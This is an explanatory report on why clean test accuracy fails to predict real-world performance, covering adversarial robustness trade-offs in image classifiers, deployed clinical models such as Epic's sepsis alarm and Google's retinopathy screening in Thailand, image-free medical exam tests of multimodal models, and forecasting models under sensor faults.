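Clean accuracy can predict accuracy well on new photographs that nobody has picked or altered to make the classifier fail, but it can be useless for predicting accuracy under attack. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested an ordinary classifier that labeled 95.7 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. When they altered each photograph, changing no color value by more than 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, the classifier got every one wrong.

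An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Some defenses work well against the alterations their designers anticipated, but a classifier that resists one kind of attack may fail completely under another.

### How the attack and the defense work

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its *loss*, a number that grows as the answers get worse. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move the weights. An attacker with a copy of the model can do the same calculation for an image's pixels and change them in the direction that raises the loss. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image a little in that direction, then pulls it back if the total change exceeds a fixed limit. Tiny changes are enough because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values,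 and the effects of thousands of small changes add up.

*Adversarial training* makes this attack part of training. For each batch of images, the program attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the attacked images correctly. Write f for the model, θ for its weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for the change and L for the loss. The aim is to

minimize over θ the average of [the maximum over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y)].

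In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, this raised accuracy under the attack described above from 0 to 71 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 95.7 to 92.0 percent. Training also takes about ten times as much computation when each attack takes ten steps, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025). The formula covers only the changes the developer allowed, so the protection depends on the threat model.

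Four threat models are common in this research. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and δᵢ the change to value i, they are:

- ℓ∞ (read "L-infinity"): the largest |δᵢ| is at most ε. The attacker may change every pixel, but each one only slightly.
- ℓ1: |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … is at most ε. The attacker may change a few pixels a lot.
- ℓ2: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …) is at most ε. This falls between the other two.
- Rotation and shift: the attacker may turn the image by a limited angle and slide it by a limited number of pixels.

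These limits allow very different images. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the ℓ∞ limit allowed the attacker to change each of the 3,072 values by up to 4/255, for a total change of up to about 48. The ℓ1 limit allowed a total change of about 7.8, enough to turn seven values from fully dark to fully bright. Shifting a photograph by three pixels can exceed both limits, although a person would see the same picture.

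### A case where no classifier resists both

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data, resistance to one type of attack rules out resistance to another. In their data model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each item has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature x₁, …, x_d follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some positive constant α.

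If d = 10,000 and α = 2, then η = 0.02. A single weak feature predicts the right label only 50.8 percent of the time, but the sign of the weak features' sum predicts it 97.7 percent of the time. A classifier could therefore rely on either the strong feature or the sum of the weak ones.

An ℓ∞ attack of size 2η, here 0.04, barely changes the strong feature, which stays close to 1 or −1. But it can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, which cuts the accuracy of a classifier that relies on their sum from 97.7 to 2.3 percent. An ℓ1 attack of size 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, which defeats any classifier that relies on that feature alone, but it hardly changes the sum of the weak features, which averages 200 in magnitude.

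Using both kinds of feature doesn't help. The theorem states that for every classifier,

½ × (error under ℓ∞ attacks of size 2η + error under ℓ1 attacks of size 2) ≥ ½.

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 does just as well.

In the proof, the ℓ∞ attack reverses the weak features of an item labeled +1, so the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. The ℓ1 attack reverses the strong feature of an item labeled −1, which produces the same pattern. The two attacked items follow the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same argument works with the labels exchanged, so a classifier's accuracies under these two attacks add up to exactly 1. A cleverer attacker with the same limits could lower this total but not raise it. An attacker who picks the worse attack type for each item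 causes at least as much error as the average of the two.

A second theorem covers ℓ∞ attacks combined with rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. The average error is then at least ½ minus a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of positions the attacker can move the strong feature to. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

The theorems show that the conflict can come from the data, in which case better training cannot remove it. Even in Tramèr and Boneh's model, though, a classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks at some other attack sizes. They also point out that their data are much simpler than real images, so experiments are needed to show how much of the conflict exists in real images.

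### Digits and small photographs

Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers on MNIST handwritten digits against one attack type at a time and against three together. The combined training used either all three attacked versions of each image ("average") or only the one with the highest loss ("max"). The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 test images. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labeled it correctly under every attack.

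| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| Three types, average | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| Three types, max | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Training against three attacks at once gave only about 50 percent accuracy on a dataset where clean accuracy is nearly perfect. A model that matched each specialist on its own attack could have reached 71.8 percent. Ranking the models by clean accuracy also comes close to reversing the more useful ranking in the last column. The model with the lowest clean accuracy is the best in that column, the one with the highest ties for worst, and Kendall's tau between the two columns, corrected for the tie, is −0.69.

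The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10. The classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks got 71.0 percent right under those attacks but only 16.4 percent under ℓ1 attacks. The "max" model, which was trained against both attack types, got 61.1 percent right when the attacker could choose either, five points below the 66.2 percent possible without a trade-off. Its clean accuracy was 91.2 percent, compared with 92.0 percent for the ℓ∞ model. It is the better choice under the break-even formula if at least 2 percent of the inputs come from attackers who can use both types.

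Rotations and shifts gave a similar result. The ℓ∞ model's accuracy fell to 8.7 percent when the attacker could choose between adding ℓ∞ noise and rotating or shifting the image. A model trained only on rotated and shifted images had 0 percent accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Training on both gave 65.7 percent accuracy, below the 71.0 percent that was possible.

### Gradient masking

Part of the failure on MNIST comes from the way adversarial training finds its attacks. It uses PGD, which needs a gradient to follow. A network can defeat PGD by becoming harder to fool, or merely by having gradients that are zero or misleading, which is called *gradient masking*. With gradient masking, changes to the image that fool the network still exist, and an attack that doesn't use gradients can find them.

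The ℓ∞ model's first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most of an MNIST image is black background with a value of 0, so brightening the background slightly does not change the layer's output, and the gradient for those pixels is zero. ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks can raise a pixel well past 0.3, but a zero gradient gives PGD no information about which pixel to raise. Under PGD with an ℓ2 limit, the model classified 78.1 percent of images correctly, compared with 74.7 percent for the model trained against that attack. Its accuracy fell to 14.0 percent under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predictions.

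The models trained against all three perturbation types also learned to mask their gradients, because masking reduces the training loss just as real robustness does. No single gradient-based attack reduced the "max" model's accuracy below 70 percent. Tramèr and Boneh found the 52.4 percent figure only by adding attacks that don't use gradients.

### Transfer between types, and why severity matters

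Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, studied larger photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. They trained classifiers against each of five attack types at several strengths. The types were ℓ∞, ℓ1, ℓ2, elastic warping, which bends the image slightly, and changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression uses. They then tested every classifier against 32 attacks.

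Training against warping gave little protection against other perturbation types. Training against the stronger warps generally raised accuracy under strong warping but lowered it under all the other types. Training against ℓ2 attacks gave slightly less protection from ℓ∞ attacks than ℓ∞ training did, but more protection from everything else.

Kang and colleagues tested a range of severities because a single one can mislead. An ε of 8 is a different severity for warping than for pixel noise, so testing each at one value may only compare a weak attack with a strong one. They recommend starting at a severity so mild that a model trained against the attack classifies attacked images about as accurately as an ordinary model classifies clean ones, and ending where the attack greatly reduces even the trained model's accuracy or confuses people. The harm from warp training was visible only across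 such a range.

Their follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), added attacks the defender has not trained for, including fog and snow placed to cause mistakes. A model's score on an attack is its accuracy across six severities, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. As ℓ∞ training became stronger, the ℓ∞ score rose from 46.4 to a peak of 89.1. The average score on six unforeseen attacks rose only to 42.3, then fell to 31.8 at the strongest setting. That was still better than an ordinary model's 14.0, so some protection transferred, but a developer who tuned the defense by its ℓ∞ score would have chosen a much stronger setting than the one that worked best against the unforeseen attacks on average.

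### How far the trade-off has narrowed

Progress since 2019 has been slow when methods are compared on the same network and against the same attacks. *S2O* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network, reporting the percentage of images the model classifies correctly under all three of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

| Method | Larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits | Smaller ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits |
|---|---|---|
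| Tramèr and Boneh's "max" (2019) | 35.6 | 56.4 |
| *RAMP* (2024) | 37.1 | 59.1 |
| *RAMP* with *S2O* (2026) | 37.5 | 59.9 |

Seven years of work added 1.9 points in one setting and 3.5 in the other, with no loss of clean accuracy. Larger networks and extra training data helped more. With both, *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reached 53.3 percent on CIFAR-10 under all three attacks, with 90.6 percent clean accuracy. Its best result on the full ImageNet was 29.1 percent. On 100 ImageNet categories, *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reported 39.7 percent in its standard setup, about two points above the best earlier method in its comparison. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes gains as still limited across all the main approaches, and larger models and ensembles as too resource-intensive to be practical.

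Attacks absent from training are even harder to withstand. Jiang and Singh's model averaged 50.9 percent accuracy over six such attacks, but it classified only 26.1 percent of images correctly under all six. A model built to withstand ordinary corruptions classified 91.1 percent of corrupted images correctly, but it classified no image correctly under all six attacks. Other defenses try to clean the image before classifying it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that DiffPure, an older such defense, kept 44.3 percent accuracy under ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The paper's newer method did better on both, although it was tuned using only ℓ∞ attacks.

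The evidence is more encouraging for a buyer who only needs to rank models. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers 1,440 training runs, all with ℓ∞ attacks, and tests the resulting models on clean images, three attack types and ordinary corruptions. The average rank correlation between these conditions was 0.795 overall, 0.850 among large models and 0.611 among small ones. However, the measure ignores the sign of each correlation, so a reversed ranking would count as agreement. The study also doesn't compare models trained against different attack types, the kind of difference that reversed the MNIST ranking.

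### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test runs the same list of attacks on every model. In an *adaptive* test, the tester studies the defense and designs attacks for it, as a real attacker could. An attack can fail even when a harmful change exists, so accuracy under a fixed list is an upper limit on accuracy against someone who is free to try other attacks. Adding attacks to the list can only lower this accuracy. Testing more images makes the figure more precise but does not remove the bias. The same holds for defenses of language models.

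The bias can be large even within a single threat model. In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a set of four complementary attacks, and used it to re-test 49 published defenses. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one defense, and more than 30 points lower for eight. AutoAttack has since become a standard test, but it still includes only a fixed set of attacks.

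Attackers can also combine perturbation types that a test applies one at a time. When Tramèr and Boneh split the attacker's limit between rotation and ℓ∞ noise, their CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 65.7 to 56.0 percent. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) allowed the full amount of both, reasoning that people can't see the noise on a rotated image. One of their models, trained on whichever of the two was worse for each image, was 49.9 percent accurate when the attacker had to choose one and 14.3 percent accurate when the attacker could use both. Training that included combined attacks raised accuracy against them to 35.3 percent.

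Certified defenses replace the search for attacks with a proof that no change within the limit alters the answer. This removes the bias under the stated threat model, but Tramèr and Boneh note that such proofs can guarantee only much lower accuracy than adversarial training achieves in tests.

A fixed test can also rank the wrong model first. Zhang and Wang's defense contains several sub-networks, or experts, some specialized in one attack type, and a router that picks an expert for each input. Under the standard ℓ∞ attacks on 100 ImageNet categories, the setting that allowed the most specialization did best, with 47.5 percent accuracy against 42.0 for the setting that allowed the least. Zhang and Wang then designed an ℓ∞ attack that steers the router toward the expert trained for ℓ1 attacks and fools that expert. Under this attack, accuracy was 15.7 percent for the setting with the most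 specialization and 38.2 percent for the one with the least.

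## Medical models in clinics: what the test set did not show

Classifiers can also fail without being attacked, as the Camelyon17 tissue models did on slides from a new hospital. Researchers found that failure in stored images, before any patient depended on the result. Problems with a widely used American sepsis alarm and an eye-screening system in Thailand were found only after clinics had begun using the systems.

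### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

Sepsis is an uncontrolled reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic medical records supplier, released a model to warn of sepsis. Every 15 minutes the model calculates a risk score from data in a patient's record, and it sets off an alert if the score is above a chosen threshold. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

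In 2021 a team at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical center, published a test of the model on its own patients. The team used the records of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 to identify which patients had developed sepsis (2,552 stays, or 7 percent), and compared these outcomes with the model's scores.

Accuracy would have been misleading here, because a model that never raises an alert would have been correct for about 93 percent of the stays. The researchers instead used the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 50 percent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the Michigan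 team measured 63 percent.

At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 843 of the flagged stays, or 12 percent, involved sepsis. Only 183 of those involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics, the group for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it reduces false alarms. A higher threshold does reduce false alarms, but it can't catch any of the cases the model missed. It also doesn't change the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

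Part of the gap between 63 percent and Epic's figures came from how Epic labeled sepsis cases. It used billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise and not clinically meaningful, while accepting that Epic's analysis was correct given those labels. Perturbing the inputs would not reveal a problem like this, but a hospital can find it by asking the vendor how it decided which patients had sepsis.

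The model could also use a shortcut, because its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. A score that rises after the order can look like a good prediction in the records but be useless on the ward. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) describes a follow-up on 77,000 adults. The AUROC was 87 percent for predictions from every stage of the stay, including those that came too late to help.

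A hospital can test for this shortcut on old records before turning on alerts. It can discard every score produced after a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, then recalculate the AUROC. A large drop means the model relied on clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran this check on the second version of Epic's model in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and the AUROC fell by only one to three points.

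### The same model at four health systems

Hospitals also differ in their patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC of the Epic sepsis model's first version ranged from 47 percent, slightly worse than guessing, to 83 percent across external validations. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at centers with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

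The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, lets hospitals adjust it to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had made this adjustment. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | AUROC (%) | Threshold needed | Encounters with sepsis (%) | Alerts that were right (%) |
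|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82 | 14 | 4.1 | 13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85 | 29 | 6.4 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 90 | 37 | 3.5 | 25 |
| MetroHealth | 92 | 35 | 1.8 | 20 |

The second version beat the first at all four sites, so a hospital choosing between the two versions could have relied on any other site's results. It would still have needed its own threshold, because at Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60 percent of its cases.

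The last column also shows why a higher AUROC need not mean more trustworthy alerts. Let s be the share of sepsis cases the model catches, f the share of other patients it flags by mistake, and p the share of patients who have sepsis. Then

share of alerts that are right = sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p)).

MetroHealth had the best AUROC and a false-alarm rate of only 4 percent, but sepsis was so rare there that four alerts in five were wrong. If sepsis had been as common as in Oregon, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, about half the alerts would have been right. A hospital that knows its sepsis rate can make this calculation before buying a model.

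A hospital can't assume that s and f will stay the same, though. The model did worse at Michigan and Oregon, where patients are more complex and sepsis tends to begin later in the stay. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those they acquire in the hospital. A hospital can check s and f by running the model on its own patients without showing staff the scores.

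Missing inputs make the Michigan result worse than it looks. The model can't score patients reliably in the first hour without a complete blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. They made up 30.1 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases and 9.8 percent of Emory's. Counting them as misses lowers the share of cases caught from 60 percent to about 42 percent at Michigan and 54 percent at Emory. A tester could have anticipated this by deleting blood counts from complete records, but only the hospital knows how often its laboratory results arrive too late for the model to use in that first hour.

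In live use, a false alarm can also end up being counted as correct. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on whether clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably when the four systems switched versions, which suggests that this effect was small. The study was not designed to determine whether the alerts saved lives.

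### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, had a better diagnostic record than the sepsis model. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away to be read, which can take up to ten weeks. Google's system could identify the disease with more than 90 percent accuracy and, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

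An earlier validation in Thailand used 25,326 photographs from the national screening program, all of them gradable, meaning clear enough to read. Using only gradable photographs is a sensible way to compare a model with human graders, but it leaves out the unreadable ones, which a clinic still has to handle.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used Google's system. They found that the clinics could not always produce images of the quality the model required. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Google had designed the model to reject poor images so that it would not misread them. The article also reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and that the model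 rejected more than a fifth of the images.

Images that the system rejects don't count as errors, so they don't lower its reported accuracy. If a system accepts 80 of 100 images and reads 95 percent of those correctly, its reported accuracy is 95 percent, but the clinic gets a correct reading for only 76 of the 100 images.

Each rejection also required the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses sometimes thought the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and spent time retaking or editing them. The system also had to upload each image for processing. At one clinic with a slow connection, where patients had been waiting since six in the morning, staff could screen only ten people in the first two hours.

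A perturbation test could have revealed much of this in advance. A tester could photograph the same eyes in good and poor light, or darken stored images in steps, and count rejections as well as wrong readings. Slowing the network would show the delays. But someone has to visit the clinics and see how dark the rooms are to choose realistic severities. Image tests also would not have shown that a rejection could cost a patient a day's wages.

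The diagnoses themselves remained accurate in clinical use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, with specialists re-reading every image as a safeguard. For sight-threatening disease, the system was 94.7 percent accurate and detected 91.4 percent of cases, compared with 93.5 percent and 84.8 percent for the specialists.

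The laboratory's estimate of accuracy on readable photographs was sound, and the 2020 fieldwork is not evidence that the model misdiagnosed people. The screening program still referred 31.5 percent of patients, whether for disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. In a country with 200 retinal specialists, that rate matters as much to the health ministry as accuracy does.

### Exam questions without the pictures

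General-purpose models that accept images and text now do well on medical exams. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they rely on the images by removing them from multiple-choice questions in two benchmarks named after medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. On JAMA, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86.6 to 82.9 percent, and GPT-5 was then OpenAI's newest model. Most of the JAMA questions evidently don't need the picture, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

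Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing among the five options would give 20 percent accuracy.

| Model | All NEJM questions, with image (%) | Without (%) | 175 image-dependent questions, with image (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
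| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

Ranking the models by the last column would penalize the right behavior. GPT-4o came last because it often refused to answer, which is what a doctor should do when the scan is missing. The other four models got over a third of the questions right without the evidence needed to answer them. When an input is essential, testers should therefore count a refusal as correct, because otherwise a model can score higher by guessing.

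The models' success without images came largely from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7 to 20.0 percent, the same as guessing. With the image, it rose from 66.3 to 90.9 percent, because the wrong options no longer fitted the image. The original options must have contained clues, either because the models had met the questions in training or because certain diagnoses tend to appear together.

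Other results in the study are weaker. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without the image by 5.7 points, but that drop amounts to ten questions, and o4-mini's score didn't change. With the image, GPT-5 did better after the shuffle. Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised GPT-5's accuracy without the image by about five points. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model eliminates "Unknown" as a weak option rather than using it to abstain. The size of the gain fits that explanation, since guessing among four options instead of five raises the expected score from 20 to 25 percent.

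They also replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a different option, which changed the right answer but left the text the same. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8 to 47.5 percent. A model that reads images should change its answer to match the new one, though Gu and colleagues concede that some of the new images may have been harder.

Shortcuts of this kind are the easiest failures in these medical cases to catch before deployment, because the tests need only a benchmark file and no patients. Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, so a buyer should rerun the tests on the current models rather than rely on the table's scores. The study shows that exam scores overstate how well these models read images, but it did not measure how often a doctor using one would be misled.

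### Changing the cases and changing the question

People asking about their own health write differently from examiners. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), emotional wording cut GPT-5's score on one index by 39 percent, the largest fall among four leading models. All four did equally well under stress on a separate test of whether they could recognize which problems were urgent.

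In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined urgency in more detail. They gave 12 models cases from five sources, including clinical vignettes, chatbot conversations and posts from a Reddit medical forum. For each case, the models had to choose among staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. The researchers measured accuracy on 527 cases with a single agreed answer.

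The ranking stayed fairly stable when the mix of cases changed. Linzmayer and colleagues removed each source in turn and ranked the models again. Scores changed by up to 13.5 points, but Kendall's tau against the original ranking stayed between 0.758 and 0.970. Claude Opus 4.7 always ranked first and Llama 3.3 70B always ranked last. A hospital with a different mix of patients could therefore rely more on the benchmark's ranking of models than on its accuracy estimates.

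The middle of the ranking was less stable. GPT-5-mini fell from third to eighth when the Reddit posts were removed, but it had started in a group of five models only about three points apart. The correlations are also high partly because the rankings being compared share most of their cases. Removing the smallest source, for example, took away only 19 of the 527 cases. Removing HealthBench, the source of nearly half the cases, was a harder test, and tau was still 0.848.

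Changing the form of the answer had a much larger effect. Linzmayer and colleagues gave the models the same cases without asking for a label, let them reply as they would to a user, and had another model judge how urgent the advice was. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from first place, at 85 percent, to sixth, at about 72 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from eighth to first. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.33.

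In conversation, every model also more often made the more dangerous error of recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rate rose from 7.1 to 25.6 percent. In emergencies, the models often suggested calling a doctor or visiting urgent care and listed the reasons for going to the emergency department only further down. The judging was imperfect, but the judge agreed with the two human raters on 75 and 84 percent of replies, more often than the raters agreed with each other (73 percent). It also showed no consistent tendency to understate urgency.

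A company building a symptom chatbot could run this comparison before launch, and it should not choose a model by its multiple-choice score. Its choice should also depend on whether it considers underestimating or overestimating urgency the worse mistake. Even on the multiple-choice version, Gemini 2.5 Pro was six points less accurate than Claude Opus 4.7, but it underestimated urgency in only 2.5 percent of cases and recognized 260 of the 262 emergencies.

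### When people use the model

Testing a model alone misses failures in how people use it, however many ways the tester perturbs its inputs. The judge in AcuityBench read every reply to the end, but a frightened patient may stop at the first sentence, and a clinician may ask the wrong question or accept a wrong answer.

In one randomized pilot, *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, teams of students worked through simulated emergencies with or without a language model. Teams with the model did not make faster or more accurate decisions. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer, while the other teams varied but generally did better. The teams with the model talked less among themselves and often deferred to it. Observers suspected that poorly worded prompts and overreliance contributed to the mistakes, though the researchers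 did not measure prompt quality.

A trial with 68 medical students had the opposite result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model identified the correct diagnosis in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for students without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 percent of the students with the model diagnosed it correctly, and none of the others did.

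The tasks may explain the difference. A student puzzling over a rare disease has time to read and benefits from a model's wide knowledge, whereas a trauma team has to act quickly and loses time whenever it stops to consult a screen. Two small trials with students can't establish that, and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the wider evidence on clinicians as limited and mixed. A hospital that wants to know how well its own staff will work with a model has to test it with them, starting in simulations, where mistakes can't harm patients.

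A hospital can also change how staff use the model. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the model's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

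## Forecasting models with faulty sensors: the ranking survives some faults and not others

Forecasting models predict the next values of a series, such as electricity demand or air temperature, from its recent history. Like the sepsis model that needed a blood count, they depend on inputs that can be missing or wrong, because the history often comes from sensors that drift, freeze or drop readings. But researchers usually rank these models by their average error on clean data.

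*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasting models on clean and faulted versions of the same histories. The models included simple rules, such as repeating the last value, and *foundation models*, which were pretrained on large collections of series and not trained further for this test. The six datasets cover electricity transformers, electricity load and weather, and each contains 7 to 321 series. The models received 336 past readings of every series and predicted the next 96. Their score was the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between forecast and actual value, so lower is better.

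### Four kinds of fault

An *observation-level* fault corrupts readings for a while but leaves the process behind them unchanged. A *mechanism-level* fault alters the pattern that generates the data, and the change persists. Zhao and colleagues built two faults of each kind:

- Time-warped shock (observation-level, single series): a sensor spikes briefly, and a delay in the data pipeline shifts or stretches the spike in time.
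- Dependency fracture (observation-level, several series): two meters on a power line normally rise together after a surge, but in the faulted data one rises late, rises too much or even falls. Each series looks plausible by itself.
- Regime change with missing data (mechanism-level, single series): a power grid's readings switch to a new trend, daily cycle and volatility, as in an emergency, and the monitoring system drops blocks of readings around the switch.
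- Cascading sensor failure (mechanism-level, several series): a sensor at the start of a process drifts, sticks or saturates. The error spreads after a delay to the series that depend on it, and some of their readings drop out.

Each fault has five severities. With six datasets, that makes 120 configurations, each with 20 pairs of clean and faulted histories.

A fault at a random time might fall where it hardly affects the forecast. To avoid this, the benchmark gives every candidate stretch of history a score:

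score = λ₁ × change + λ₂ × cycle + λ₃ × volatility + λ₄ × influence.

"Change" is high when a simple predictor fitted to one half of the stretch predicts the other half badly, which suggests that the pattern changes within the stretch. "Cycle" is high near the peaks and troughs of the main cycle, and "volatility" is high where the series has a lot of fine variation. For "influence", the program hides the stretch from a reference model and measures how much the forecast changes. The weights λ differ between faults. The program then places the faults in stretches picked at random from those with the highest scores, so they do more damage than they would at random times.

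### What happened to the rankings

Zhao and colleagues count a catastrophic failure whenever a fault multiplies a model's error by ten or more in one configuration.

| Fault | Median increase in error | Spearman's rho between clean and faulted rankings | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | 3.7% | 0.925 | 0 |
| Dependency fracture | 0.1% | 0.952 | 0 |
| Regime change with missing data | about 18,000% | 0.032 | 537 |
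| Cascading sensor failure | about 1,400% | 0.055 | 347 |

All 884 catastrophic failures came from the two mechanism-level faults, making up 86 percent of the results for regime change and 56 percent of those for cascades. The ranking of models on clean data barely predicted which would do well under either fault, but it changed little under the observation-level faults. This stability is less meaningful for dependency fractures, which changed the errors too little to alter the ranking much.

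The sharpest contrast is between TimesFM, a foundation model, and two older recurrent networks, GRU and LSTM, which process a series one step at a time and carry a summary forward. TimesFM had the second-lowest MSE on clean data, at 0.516, but averaged 162.7 on faulted histories. GRU and LSTM ranked 12th and 14th on clean data, with MSEs of 0.680 and 0.733, but averaged 0.775 and 0.780 on faulted histories.

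The break-even formula also works for errors. GRU has a lower expected error than TimesFM if more than about one history in a thousand contains faults like these. At the mildest severity, the break-even share is only 1.4 percent.

### Is accuracy opposed to robustness?

The main result of *TS-Fault* is a negative correlation between clean accuracy and robustness across the 21 models (rho = −0.544), which suggests that the more accurate models are less robust. However, this correlation is based on ranking robustness by median relative degradation, which favors models with high clean error. Ranking the models by their average error under faults gives a different result.

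| Model | Clean MSE (rank) | Average faulted MSE (rank) | Robustness rank by relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 (1) | 21.6 (4) | 7 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 (2) | 162.7 (20) | 18 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 (3) | 83.2 (11) | 21 |
| GRU | 0.680 (12) | 0.775 (1) | 3 |
| LSTM | 0.733 (14) | 0.780 (2) | 2 |
| Naive (repeats the last value) | 1.238 (21) | 129.5 (18) | 4 |

Naive has the highest error on clean data, and N-BEATS has the lowest. Naive ranks as more robust than N-BEATS even though its error with faulty sensors is six times as large.

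For all 21 models, the squared differences between the clean ranks and the ranks by faulted error add up to 1,460, so

rho = 1 − 6 × 1,460 ÷ (21 × 440) = 0.05.

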